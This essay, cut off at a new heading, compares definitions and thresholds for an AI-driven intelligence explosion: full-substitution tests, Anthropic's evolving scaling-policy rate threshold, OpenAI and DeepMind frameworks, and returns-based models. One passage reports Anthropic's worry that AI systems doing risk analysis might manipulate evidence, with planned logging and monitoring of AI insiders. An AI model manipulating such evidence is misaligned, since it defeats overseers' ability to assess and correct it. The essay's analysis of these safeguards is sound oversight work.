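Full substitution looks easier to recognise than a speed-up, because nobody has to imagine employees working at four times normal speed. A company has reached it if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary, reports that Anthropic included this test in version 3.1 of its scaling policy. The test is much harder to pass than AI R&D-4, the junior-researcher test that Anthropic adopted in 2025.

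The blog Planned Obsolescence draws the line elsewhere, counting AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. By that standard, keeping the staff would make progress less than a third faster than with AI alone. The blog also warns that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the expected wait.

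The AI Futures Project splits the replacement of researchers into stages. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that had to be as productive as a company's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The main milestone in the December 2025 model is the automated coder, which is less demanding. An automated coder would get as much done alone as all the human coders at a company of that time would without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

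The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, must be an automated coder and also replace people's research taste, meaning their skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Its taste must be as good as if every researcher at the company were as skilled as the best one, and it may use 1% of the company's computing power for this. The earlier definition was more demanding, as it also required the AI to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the best researchers.

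The automated coder and the Planned Obsolescence test can give different results. If AI alone equalled the human coders alone, but the two together were much faster than either, the company would have an automated coder and still have good reason to keep its staff.

Full substitution might also arrive without much acceleration. Suppose an AI researcher costs the same as a human one and works at the same speed. A company that kept its staff and spent the same amount again on AI would have twice as many researchers. If the AI Futures Model's square-root rule applies to research as well as coding, this would give a labour acceleration of only about 1.4x, which fails the 2x test. In practice, AI would probably be faster and soon cheaper, which would increase the acceleration.

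The bigger worry is that a test for full substitution would miss large speed-ups that come before it. If AI does nine-tenths of researchers' former work almost instantly, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth and finish the same total work up to ten times faster, but the company still needs them. Greenblatt's 10x AI is only as good as a median engineer at a top company, so the better half of the staff would keep their jobs, yet he guessed that it would make overall progress about 3.2x faster.

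The delay could last years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, but only to a bit below 30%. A company that waited for full substitution before improving its security could spend a long time developing AI several times faster than before without better precautions.

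Even so, there is a reason to date the intelligence explosion from full automation, as the AI Futures Project does. While people still do a tenth of the work, they limit the speed-up to about ten times, however good AI becomes at the rest. Once AI can do that tenth too, the limit disappears, and each improvement in the AI can improve the whole research process. But computing power can still run short, and in some of the project's simulations the explosion stalls after full automation until the company gets more of it.

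## The case for a rate threshold that also requires AI to be the cause

A company could count as having an intelligence explosion under a labour measure even if it had too few chips to progress quickly, or under a measure of rate alone just because it had spent a lot of money. Anthropic's current threshold, which took several attempts to word, is meant to avoid both mistakes by requiring fast progress and a plausible case that AI is causing it.

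### From February to July 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, had one threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if Anthropic determined that the model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had already spelled out AI R&D-5 this way in 2025. Version 3.0 dropped the junior-researcher test, AI R&D-4, along with a promise to write an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from a model that passed it.

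Readers soon noticed that compressing two years into one could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. In April, Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it had meant capabilities. It added in a footnote that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made substantive changes to the threshold, although Anthropic presented them as a clarification that left the policy largely the same. It replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress the company would expect without significant AI contributions. It also required a plausible link between the doubling in the rate of progress and the automation of research. Full substitution at "competitive costs", defined as within a factor of five, became an alternative way to reach the threshold.

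The new baseline could have made a large difference. If a chip shortage had halved the rate of progress and help from AI had then doubled it, the field would have met the rate requirement in version 3.1 while progressing only at its original rate.

This case of flat progress led Anthropic to revise the threshold again in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires progress to be double both the rate expected without AI, as before, and the historical rate. It also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, whereas in April it was enough that the trend "could lead to" this. Versions 3.2 and 3.3, released in between, did not change the AI research threshold, and Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the latest version on December 2, 2026.

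Anthropic admitted in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning it is hard to turn into something anyone can check. The company wants to detect the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", or AI making AI better at an increasing pace.

### What each clause excludes

The rate requirement in the July version comes down to one inequality. Let A be the actual rate of progress, N the rate Anthropic would expect now without significant AI contributions, and H the fastest extended rate it has observed without them. The requirement is

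A ≥ 2 × max(N, H)

In other words, the actual rate must be at least double the larger of the two baselines. The April version required only A ≥ 2N. A test with the same multiple that ignored the cause would require only A ≥ 2H. Here is how these tests apply to four invented situations, with progress measured in points a year on a capability test.

| Situation | H | N | A | Any cause (A ≥ 2H) | April (A ≥ 2N) | July (both) |
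|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a chip shortage | 10 | 6 | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| Spending boom, no help from AI | 10 | 20 | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Spending boom, some help from AI | 10 | 15 | 24 | Yes | No | No |
| AI doubles a steady rate | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A 1.5x test that ignores cause would give the same results here as the 2x one. Both spending booms would count as explosions, whereas under the July version only the case in which AI has doubled a steady rate counts.

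The boom with some help from AI is the awkward case. Progress is running at 2.4 times its old rate, and AI accounts for a good part of the increase, because the rate would be 15 without it, not 24. But 24 is only 1.6 times 15, so the requirement isn't met. That is consistent, since AI would have raised the rate by the same proportion without the boom. But a legislature that needs three years to pass a law still has to deal with progress at 2.4 times the old rate, whatever the cause.

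H must come from a period without significant AI contributions, because if it were the fastest rate so far, every speed-up from AI would raise the threshold for the next one. Progress could then get faster by a third with each generation of models and never be double the previous record. Anthropic also requires H to cover at least three model generations, so that one unusually good release can't set it.

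Under the same condition, a judgment about the cause of an old speed-up can decide whether a new one counts. Suppose progress rises from 10 points a year to 15 and stays there for three generations. If Anthropic decides that its researchers caused the rise, H becomes 15 and the next threshold is at least 30. If it decides that AI caused the rise, H stays at 10 and the threshold may still be 20.

Under the causal clause, the doubling counts only if it is plausibly "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering. Anthropic lists increased headcount, compute and general productivity as explanations that don't count. If a company doubles its research staff, its next model will probably be better, but the company has to recruit again to get another speed-up of the same kind. Similarly, another speed-up from compute requires more chips. An AI that does research is different,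 because improving the AI also improves the researcher.

The distinction isn't perfectly clear. A better model earns more money, which pays for more staff and chips. That is a kind of feedback loop, though it runs through customers, lenders and chip factories. The term "general productivity" is even vaguer, and Anthropic doesn't define it. A coding assistant that saves every employee an hour a day might count as general productivity or as the automation of engineering, depending on who describes it.

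The causal clause is needed because N, the rate of progress without AI, can only be estimated. If N could be observed, the clause would be redundant, since AI must be responsible for any progress beyond what would happen without it. With only an estimate of N, the clause works as a check on that estimate. A company that thinks AI has doubled its speed should be able to point to research that AI is doing.

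The clause also narrows what AI must contribute. The forum thread behind the 1.5x proposal left open whether AI systems that help to train reasoning models are doing research. Marking a million answers is a significant contribution, but calling it the automation of research is a stretch. An AI that designs and mass-produces new training environments, the thread's other example, would be doing work that engineers could recognise as their own. If that made progress fast enough, it would probably meet the July threshold.

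Finally, Anthropic can meet the threshold with a doubling that it "observes or expects". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that expectations matter because, by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research that produced the tested models is over. Anthropic has told investors that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. In November it relied on the "observes or expects" wording when it determined that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

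### Why not just measure the rate?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published five days after version 3.1 took effect, gives the fullest explanation. Anthropic's concern is "a feedback loop in which AI development accelerates AI development". Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

Anthropic therefore considers the relevant quantity to be AI-attributable acceleration, the part of a speed-up that AI causes by contributing to research. The overall pace of a company using the model also depends on headcount, tooling and compute. A threshold based only on that pace "would trigger on any of them", so it would not isolate the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

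Anthropic rejects the labour measure in the same passage. Each improvement tends to take more research effort than the last, so Anthropic would expect that, with everything else held constant, doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling headcount or productivity. A labour test set at 2x would therefore be met well before the change that worries the company.

The lower the threshold, the more it matters to require that AI be the cause. An early warning has to come before progress becomes extreme, so its threshold must be a modest multiple, which ordinary events can also produce. At 1.5x or 2x, a good idea and a large chip order might be enough. At 10x, the cause would hardly matter for detection, because it is difficult to imagine reaching that rate by hiring or borrowing.

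The cause also matters because the safeguards tied to the threshold are partly meant to guard against AI systems. When the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including concerning behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". It also warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and might be good at manipulating evidence, so it recommends that the industry treat much of the key evidence as possibly suspect.

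These precautions would not be a sensible response to faster progress caused by a boom in data-centre construction. Requiring AI to be the cause limits the alarm to the kind of acceleration the precautions are meant to address.

AI progress that sped up just as much because of a spending boom could still be dangerous, and a government could set one threshold for any speedup and another for a speedup caused by AI. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. A 1.5x speedup from any cause would be a natural choice for one of these.

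### Ruling out without ruling in

Anthropic rejects the overall rate of progress as a definition but still uses it as evidence. The company reasons that if overall capabilities show no acceleration, it can be "reasonably sure" there is no AI-driven acceleration. If they do show one, it has to investigate further, because a rise in the overall rate doesn't by itself establish that AI is the cause.

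This definition is appealing because it makes an intelligence explosion easy to rule out. An analyst plots the capabilities of successive models and looks for a bend in the line. The harder question of whether AI caused the bend arises only if there is one, so until then nobody has to estimate how AI affects each researcher or imagine the company without it.

Anthropic also needed a new way to show that a model's capabilities fell short. It used to rely on a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't be speeding up research very much. But Claude Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on those tasks. Anthropic accepted that they no longer provided this evidence.

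The argument as Anthropic stated it in April has a flaw, though. AI can speed up progress while the overall rate stays flat, if something else slows progress by the same amount. The chip shortage in the table above comes close to this. AI has doubled the rate from 6 to 12, but an analyst comparing 12 with the old rate of 10 would see hardly any change. The rules then in force compared progress only with N, so the company might have reached its threshold with very little change in the trend to alert it.

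The July revision fixes this, at least for the threshold, by changing the question. Progress must now also be double H, so a rate below 2H means the company hasn't observed the required acceleration, whatever AI is contributing. But a flat line still doesn't show that AI is contributing little, only that any contribution isn't yet enough to produce the kind of speed-up Anthropic has decided to count.

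Even then, a flat line only covers the models already plotted on it. It provides little evidence about a system that began doing research last month, because that system's effects will appear in the next model or the one after. If expecting a doubling is enough to cross the threshold, a company can't use past data alone to show that it hasn't crossed.

When the trend in AI capabilities bends upward, Anthropic asks whether AI caused the bend and whether the jump in capabilities means that the pace of progress will stay higher. These questions can have different answers. A company might train an unusually large model that lands well above the trend, then take just as long as before to produce the next improvement. Capabilities would have jumped once without a lasting change in pace, so the jump would be a poor reason to expect further acceleration.

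Anthropic also considers whether a model could speed up research dramatically through some narrow skill, without being able to replace most researchers. It thinks this is unlikely by default, because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a narrow contribution would have to be extreme to double the pace. It also expects that such a skill would be obvious to the people working with it. The first claim seems reasonable, but the second is less convincing because Anthropic has missed an acceleration before.

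### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI combines speed with a cause. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model can reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in either of two ways. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months.

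At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The old version was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

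The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar pair of tests. The first is whether AI can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The second is whether the use of AI in development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates, though the framework doesn't specify how much faster.

| Threshold | Multiple | Baseline | Duration | Causal clause |
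|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | 2x | Progress in 2018–2024 | One year | The model must be able to produce the speed-up |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | 2x | Expected rate without significant AI contributions | No minimum | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | 2x | The same, and also the fastest rate without them over at least three model generations | No minimum | As in version 3.1, and further acceleration must seem likely |
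| OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | 5x | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Several months | The model must cause the improvement |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | None given | The use of AI must produce the faster progress |

All of these thresholds require AI to be the cause, so none of them matches the test from the forum thread, which applies whatever the cause. Only Anthropic's later versions specify how strong the evidence for a causal link has to be. OpenAI's threshold expresses the requirement only through the verb "cause", and it is unclear how OpenAI would treat an improvement if half of its speed came from a new data centre.

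A generational improvement that took a year at the old rate would take six months at 2x and about ten weeks at 5x. OpenAI also requires the pace to last. Three months at 5x would bring fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone could confirm that the lagging indicator had been met. A company could progress at 4x for years without reaching the 5x threshold.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online forum post, objects to the 5x figure for this reason and contrasts it with Anthropic's 2x. It also says OpenAI's test can't be measured, because the company doesn't define a generational improvement, provide a way to compare releases, or specify how many months "several" means. These seem fair criticisms of the lagging indicator. The leading indicator is meant to be triggered sooner, but "superhuman research scientist" is also a very high bar,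 and an AI well short of it might already have doubled the pace of progress.

A fixed baseline does have one advantage. 2024 is over, so OpenAI can't revise that year's progress in light of a new theory about what AI contributed, although people can still argue about how to measure it. Anthropic's N, by contrast, changes every year, and nobody will ever observe it.

### Who decides what is plausible?

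The obvious objection to "plausibly attributable" is that the company being judged decides what is plausible. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. In April, the officer's judgment was the main reason for concluding that Claude Mythos Preview fell short. Anthropic called that judgment informed but conceded that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

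Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, say that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". They also say the older policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic itself gave this problem as a reason for rewriting the policy.

The rewrite weakened this incentive but did not remove it. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic has a model that crosses the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A company in the lead therefore still risks a delay if it finds that AI is the cause.

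The rules on outside review make this worse. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one it has concluded crosses this same threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model falls short, it also doesn't have to get the review that might have caught the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company but is separate from its board, can still ask for a review, and Anthropic can volunteer for one.

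More precise wording may not help much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that the threshold definitions had become more detailed by August 2026. He complained that the report he was discussing conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

OpenAI is in a similar position. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a group of the company's own leaders that reviews the safety evidence and advises the rest of the leadership. According to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators.

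A defender of the clause can reply that "plausible" is a low standard, which makes it much harder for Anthropic to deny that the threshold applies than if the clause required proof beyond reasonable doubt. To deny that it applies to an observed doubling, the company has to maintain that automation isn't even a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling, or that further acceleration is unlikely.

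Companies also sometimes make judgments that go against their own interests. OpenAI put Astra in its Critical category for cybersecurity, and Anthropic decided in November that it had met its AI research threshold. Anthropic's admission is weaker evidence than it might be, because it appeared in a share prospectus and investors may welcome news that a company's research is speeding up. It also depends on forecasts that outsiders can't examine. According to Zinner, the filing leaves out which models the forecasts cover and the size and timing of the expected acceleration.

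Outside reviewers have had some success with past data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

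Ideally, a reviewer would catch this, though METR's independence has limits. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 that autumn without pay and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off.

The post on OpenAI's red line proposes removing the judgment altogether. A company would have to halt when an independent body found that its model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two months. That is far easier to check than a counterfactual. But this limit is on what a model can do, so it would apply at the same point whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, and whether people or AI were doing the research.

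A better remedy might be to keep the causal clause but put the burden of proof on the company. Outsiders can estimate the overall rate of progress from released models without the company's help. If that rate reached the threshold, reviewers with access to the company's unredacted data could assume that AI was responsible unless the company persuaded them that money, staff or a human idea explained it instead. A company that had simply bought many chips should be able to show this easily from its purchase records. The arrangement would still miss an acceleration among unreleased models, where a feedback loop would presumably appear first.

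## The case for judging by a self-sustaining rise and not by a fixed multiple

Under Anthropic's current threshold, a doubling in the rate of progress counts only if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If an intelligence explosion is defined as a self-sustaining rise, that condition matters far more than the doubling, because a field can move very fast without each gain in capability bringing the next one sooner.

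Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) took this view in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most from leading AI companies and universities. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then develops even more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time". Under this definition, the process no longer needs people past a certain point.

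This definition contains no number, and the participants mostly expected large speed-ups to come before an explosion. Seventeen of them described AI starting as a tool that makes researchers faster and gradually becoming able to run whole research cycles. One imagined an assistant that would make coding five times faster, and Field and colleagues place such an assistant in the earliest stage. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were, though nearly everyone was willing to discuss an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research.

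### Each jump sooner than the last

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) defines acceleration more exactly. AI progress accelerates if each increment of capability, such as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, "happens more quickly than the last". A jump of that size has recently required about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. At 10x a year, that increase takes three years, so progress would be accelerating if the next jump took less than three years and the one after that was shorter still.

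Each GPT-sized jump multiplies effective compute by the same factor, so steady exponential growth doesn't count as acceleration, however fast it is. If each increment instead added a fixed amount, exponential growth would pass the test, because going from 3 to 4 units takes less time than going from 2 to 3. Field and colleagues may have had fixed amounts in mind, since they wrote that the ever-faster cycles result in "exponential growth".

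Forethought defines an intelligence explosion as accelerating progress, but its researchers do not insist on acceleration. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call the exact speed needed for an explosion "ultimately fairly arbitrary" and decline to set one. They also allow for an explosion in which AI replaces human researchers and progress becomes much faster, then stays at the new speed.

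Still, their remark about arbitrariness is a good argument for judging by whether the rise sustains itself. It is hard to see why 1.5 times the earlier rate should count as an explosion and 1.4 times should not, but there is a real difference between a feedback loop that gets stronger with each cycle and one that gets weaker.

### The returns test

Forethought explains this difference with a simple system that turns inputs into outputs and reinvests some of the outputs. If 200 units of input produce 20 units of output and the system reinvests a tenth of that output, its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%.

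Once there are 400 units of input, 1% growth takes 4 new units instead of 2. If output has doubled to 40, reinvesting a tenth of it provides those 4 units, and growth stays at 1%. If output has risen to 80, there are 8 new units and growth rises to 2%. If output has risen only to 30, there are 3 new units and growth falls to 0.75%.

The test for a self-sustaining rise is how many times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, a number that Forethought calls r. Here the output is better AI, which can do more research. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

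World population is an example of r above 1. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, as more people came up with more ways of producing food. The last of these doublings ended around 2000, and population growth has since slowed. Forethought expects any accelerating process to slow down too, because returns eventually diminish.

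AI could improve AI through three feedback loops, and Forethought estimates r for each. The percentages in the table are Forethought's rough estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The delays come from Davidson and colleagues.

| Feedback loop | Estimate of r | Chance of sustained acceleration | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | About 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% | About 3 months to train a new leading model |
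| AI designs better chips | About 4 | 65% | Many months to bring new technology into factories and produce enough chips |
| AI and robots make more chips | Above 1 | 80% | Years to build new factories |

The software estimate matters most for an explosion in the near future, and it is very uncertain. It is based partly on efficiency gains in other fields, where r ranges from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem-solving programs, with 1.4 for image recognition. Forethought adds the values of r for loops that operate together, which raises the chance of acceleration to about 75% for software and chip design combined, and 90% when chip production is included. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation, and Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note.

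The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. If AI and robots gradually took over building chip factories, each jump in capability might come sooner than the last for many years while progress was still slower than it is today. Calling this an explosion from the start would be odd, so the test of a self-sustaining rise probably needs to include a minimum speed.

The returns test also shows how a large speed-up can fade. Suppose AI takes over software research and immediately triples the rate of progress, but r is only 0.75. If research effort grows in proportion to output, each doubling of output takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which here is about 1.26 times as long. If a doubling used to take ten weeks, the next five would take roughly 3.3, 4.2, 5.3, 6.7 and 8.4 weeks. The speed-up would fall from 3x to about 1.2x in under five months. Under a threshold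 of either 1.5x or 2x, this would count as an intelligence explosion even though the speed-up was already fading.

### Two paths through 1.5x

A rate threshold has the same problem when progress doesn't fade. Suppose effective compute doubles every ten weeks, roughly the pace Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, and growth then speeds up in one of two ways.

On the stepped path, the rate doesn't change until week 8. It then rises to 1.5x, perhaps because of a good idea, and stays there. Each doubling now takes about 6.7 weeks.

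On the accelerating path, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before: 8 weeks, 6.4 weeks, 5.1 weeks, 4.1 weeks and so on. The speed-up during the nth doubling is 1.25^n, or 1.25x during the first and about 1.56x during the second.

| Threshold | Stepped path passes it | Accelerating path passes it | Time left before the accelerating path passes 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Week 8 | Week 8 | 28 weeks |
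| 2x | Never | About week 20 | 16 weeks |
| 3x | Never | About week 24 | 12 weeks |
| 5x | Never | About week 32 | 4 weeks |
| 10x | Never | About week 36 | None |

Just after week 8, effective compute is doubling every 6.7 weeks on one path and every 6.4 weeks on the other. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to notice the difference. But by the time the accelerating path passes 10x, it has multiplied effective compute by about 1,000, compared with about 31 on the stepped path.

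Raising the threshold wouldn't distinguish the two paths. At 3x, the accelerating path would look the same as one that had stepped up to 3x and stopped there. Telling them apart requires knowing how the speed of progress is changing, and a multiple only gives the speed at one time.

Assuming that each doubling takes 80% as long as the last is fairly aggressive. If software were the only source of growth, that would correspond to an r of nearly 1.5. Forethought's central estimate of r is 1.2, which would make each doubling take 89% as long as the last. Progress would then pass 1.5x after about 24 weeks and 10x after about 73. The two paths would be even harder to tell apart at first, but there would be more time to distinguish them.

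### What happens after the acceleration

The accelerating path can't continue as described, because its doubling times add up to 40 weeks and effective compute would have to become infinite by then. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a similar series in 1985. He suggested that if AI took over the work of making computers faster, their speed might double in two years, then one year, then six months, and so on until it became infinite after four years.

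Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, looks at what might happen instead in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Economists often model an explosion with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant and r sets the returns. (This r isn't quite the same as Forethought's, but 1 is the dividing line for both.) If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is any higher, capability reaches infinity on a definite date.

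Ord points out that this equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas an AI company has to design and train a new system before that system can help with the next one. He calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, whether a month or a minute, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Capability then can't become infinite by a particular date, no matter how much better each generation is, but it can still grow faster than exponentially.

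Ord thinks an explosion might well go through several phases. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate. Eventually it levels off because there is little left to improve.

A definition based on acceleration is awkward here, because each doubling comes sooner than the last only while AI is taking over. Even then, as Ord notes, the growth rate rises more slowly towards the end. In the fast exponential phase that follows, every doubling takes the same time. Applied strictly, the definition implies that the explosion ended just as progress reached its highest speed.

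Ord himself doesn't think danger requires acceleration. He expects that even a constant tenfold speed-up would introduce many of the dangers of an explosion.

Whether progress is accelerating also depends on how you measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's post on large software tasks that the time horizon at 50% reliability was already growing faster than exponentially. He may be right, but another measure of the same models could show steady growth.

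A multiple is less vulnerable to this problem. If AI lets the field reach every milestone in two-thirds of the time it would otherwise have taken, the speed-up is 1.5x whichever measure you use. The choice of measure still matters if the baseline is historical, because someone has to decide how the old trend would have continued.

The most serious difficulty for the self-sustaining position is that data from a limited period can't show whether growth will keep accelerating. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This is faster than exponential, but the growth rate might stop rising in the fourth month. Ord concludes that such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, in the sense of growth towards infinity, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He still counts them as evidence, and suggests also looking at how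 the returns are changing and how far the generation time could fall.

### What the different multiples are for

If no speed is special, the choice of multiple must depend on its purpose. The forum used 1.5x as a backstop for a labour test, Anthropic uses 2x as an early warning, and OpenAI uses 5x to mark its Critical level.

In its survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked about 3x because a speed-up that large might indicate that AI was transforming research productivity. The question didn't require acceleration, so a steady 3x over two years would count, just as a gradual rise from 1x to 5x would.

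METR also asked how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' stayed close to 20%. The experts thought such an acceleration more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians deserve little weight.

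In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also ran a larger survey to collect forecasts of how AI research might lead to an intelligence explosion. The highlights in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cover coding scores, hiring and data centres, but include no forecast of a speed multiple. They also give a reason to be careful with expert forecasts. The median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of its problems soon after the survey closed.

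The best-known tenfold figure comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The survey asked about an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* presents this as the survey's definition of an intelligence explosion and reports that 53% of respondents thought an explosion was at least 50% likely. The 53% figure slightly overstates the result because it includes people who chose "about even chance", which covered 41% to 60%.

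The survey's question specifies a cause and a deadline as well as a multiple, and it concerns technology in general. AI progress could become ten times faster without reaching the survey's threshold if research on medicines or batteries still had to wait for slow physical experiments. A tenfold threshold is useful for asking whether AI will transform the world, but a company that waited until it was reached before improving its security would act much too late.

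Some discussions of how fast AI progress could eventually become use much larger multiples. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that effective compute could double every day or so, about 100 times the recent rate. In one AI 2027 scenario, the speed-up in AI research reaches a millionfold. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, explained in the comments on the forum version of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that the two figures have different baselines. The 100x is relative to today's progress, while the millionfold is relative to the rate people could manage without AI at that future point.

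### How many jumps have to be faster?

Another commenter in the same thread objected that "each increment more quickly than the last" doesn't specify how many increments there have to be. Even a one-time speed-up makes at least one increment faster than the one before, and physical limits will eventually end any run of faster increments. The commenter thought it more useful to track when AI starts to take over research, how suddenly it does so, and how high and how soon progress levels off. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), had raised the similar question of how big, long and fast an explosion must be to count as one.

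Requiring two doublings in a row to be faster than the one before wouldn't exclude the stepped path. On that path, the rise to 1.5x comes partway through a doubling, which therefore takes about 9.3 weeks instead of ten. The next takes 6.7 weeks, so the path meets the requirement even though the rate has changed only once. Requiring three would exclude the stepped path, but the accelerating path wouldn't meet that requirement until about week 20, when it also passes 2x.

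Real data would make this slower, because small increments are hard to measure and large ones take years. If a GPT-sized jump takes three years and each later jump takes 80% as long as the one before, the next three will take more than five years in total. There may also be few such jumps to observe. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software improvements could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, or about four GPT-sized jumps. If the rule required three faster jumps, we might not be able to confirm a software explosion until most of it was over.

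A defender of the 1.5x threshold can therefore accept that acceleration is what matters and still prefer the threshold as an early warning. Progress has to pass 1.5x on the way to 10x, unless it jumps straight to a very high speed. In the example above, an alarm at 1.5x leaves 28 weeks to prepare, compared with 16 weeks at 2x and four at 5x. The 1.5x alarm would also go off falsely on the stepped path, which is acceptable if the response is more frequent testing but probably not if it is a halt to development.

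After such an alarm, it is most useful to learn whether the speed-up is likely to continue. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. If AI is shortening the time between generations, further acceleration is more likely. Acceleration could still continue with a steady generation time if the improvements between generations keep getting larger.

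## Whether a 1.5-fold change in the rate can be measured

An alarm at 1.5x is useful only if somebody can tell when progress has reached that speed. The natural approach is to plot the scores of leading models over time and check whether the line has become steeper. A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of questions or tasks, can't do this for long. As Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and further improvement no longer shows. Very hard benchmarks can't show differences between weaker models. GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score zero on research-level mathematics, although GPT-2 was much better.

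### Putting every model on one scale

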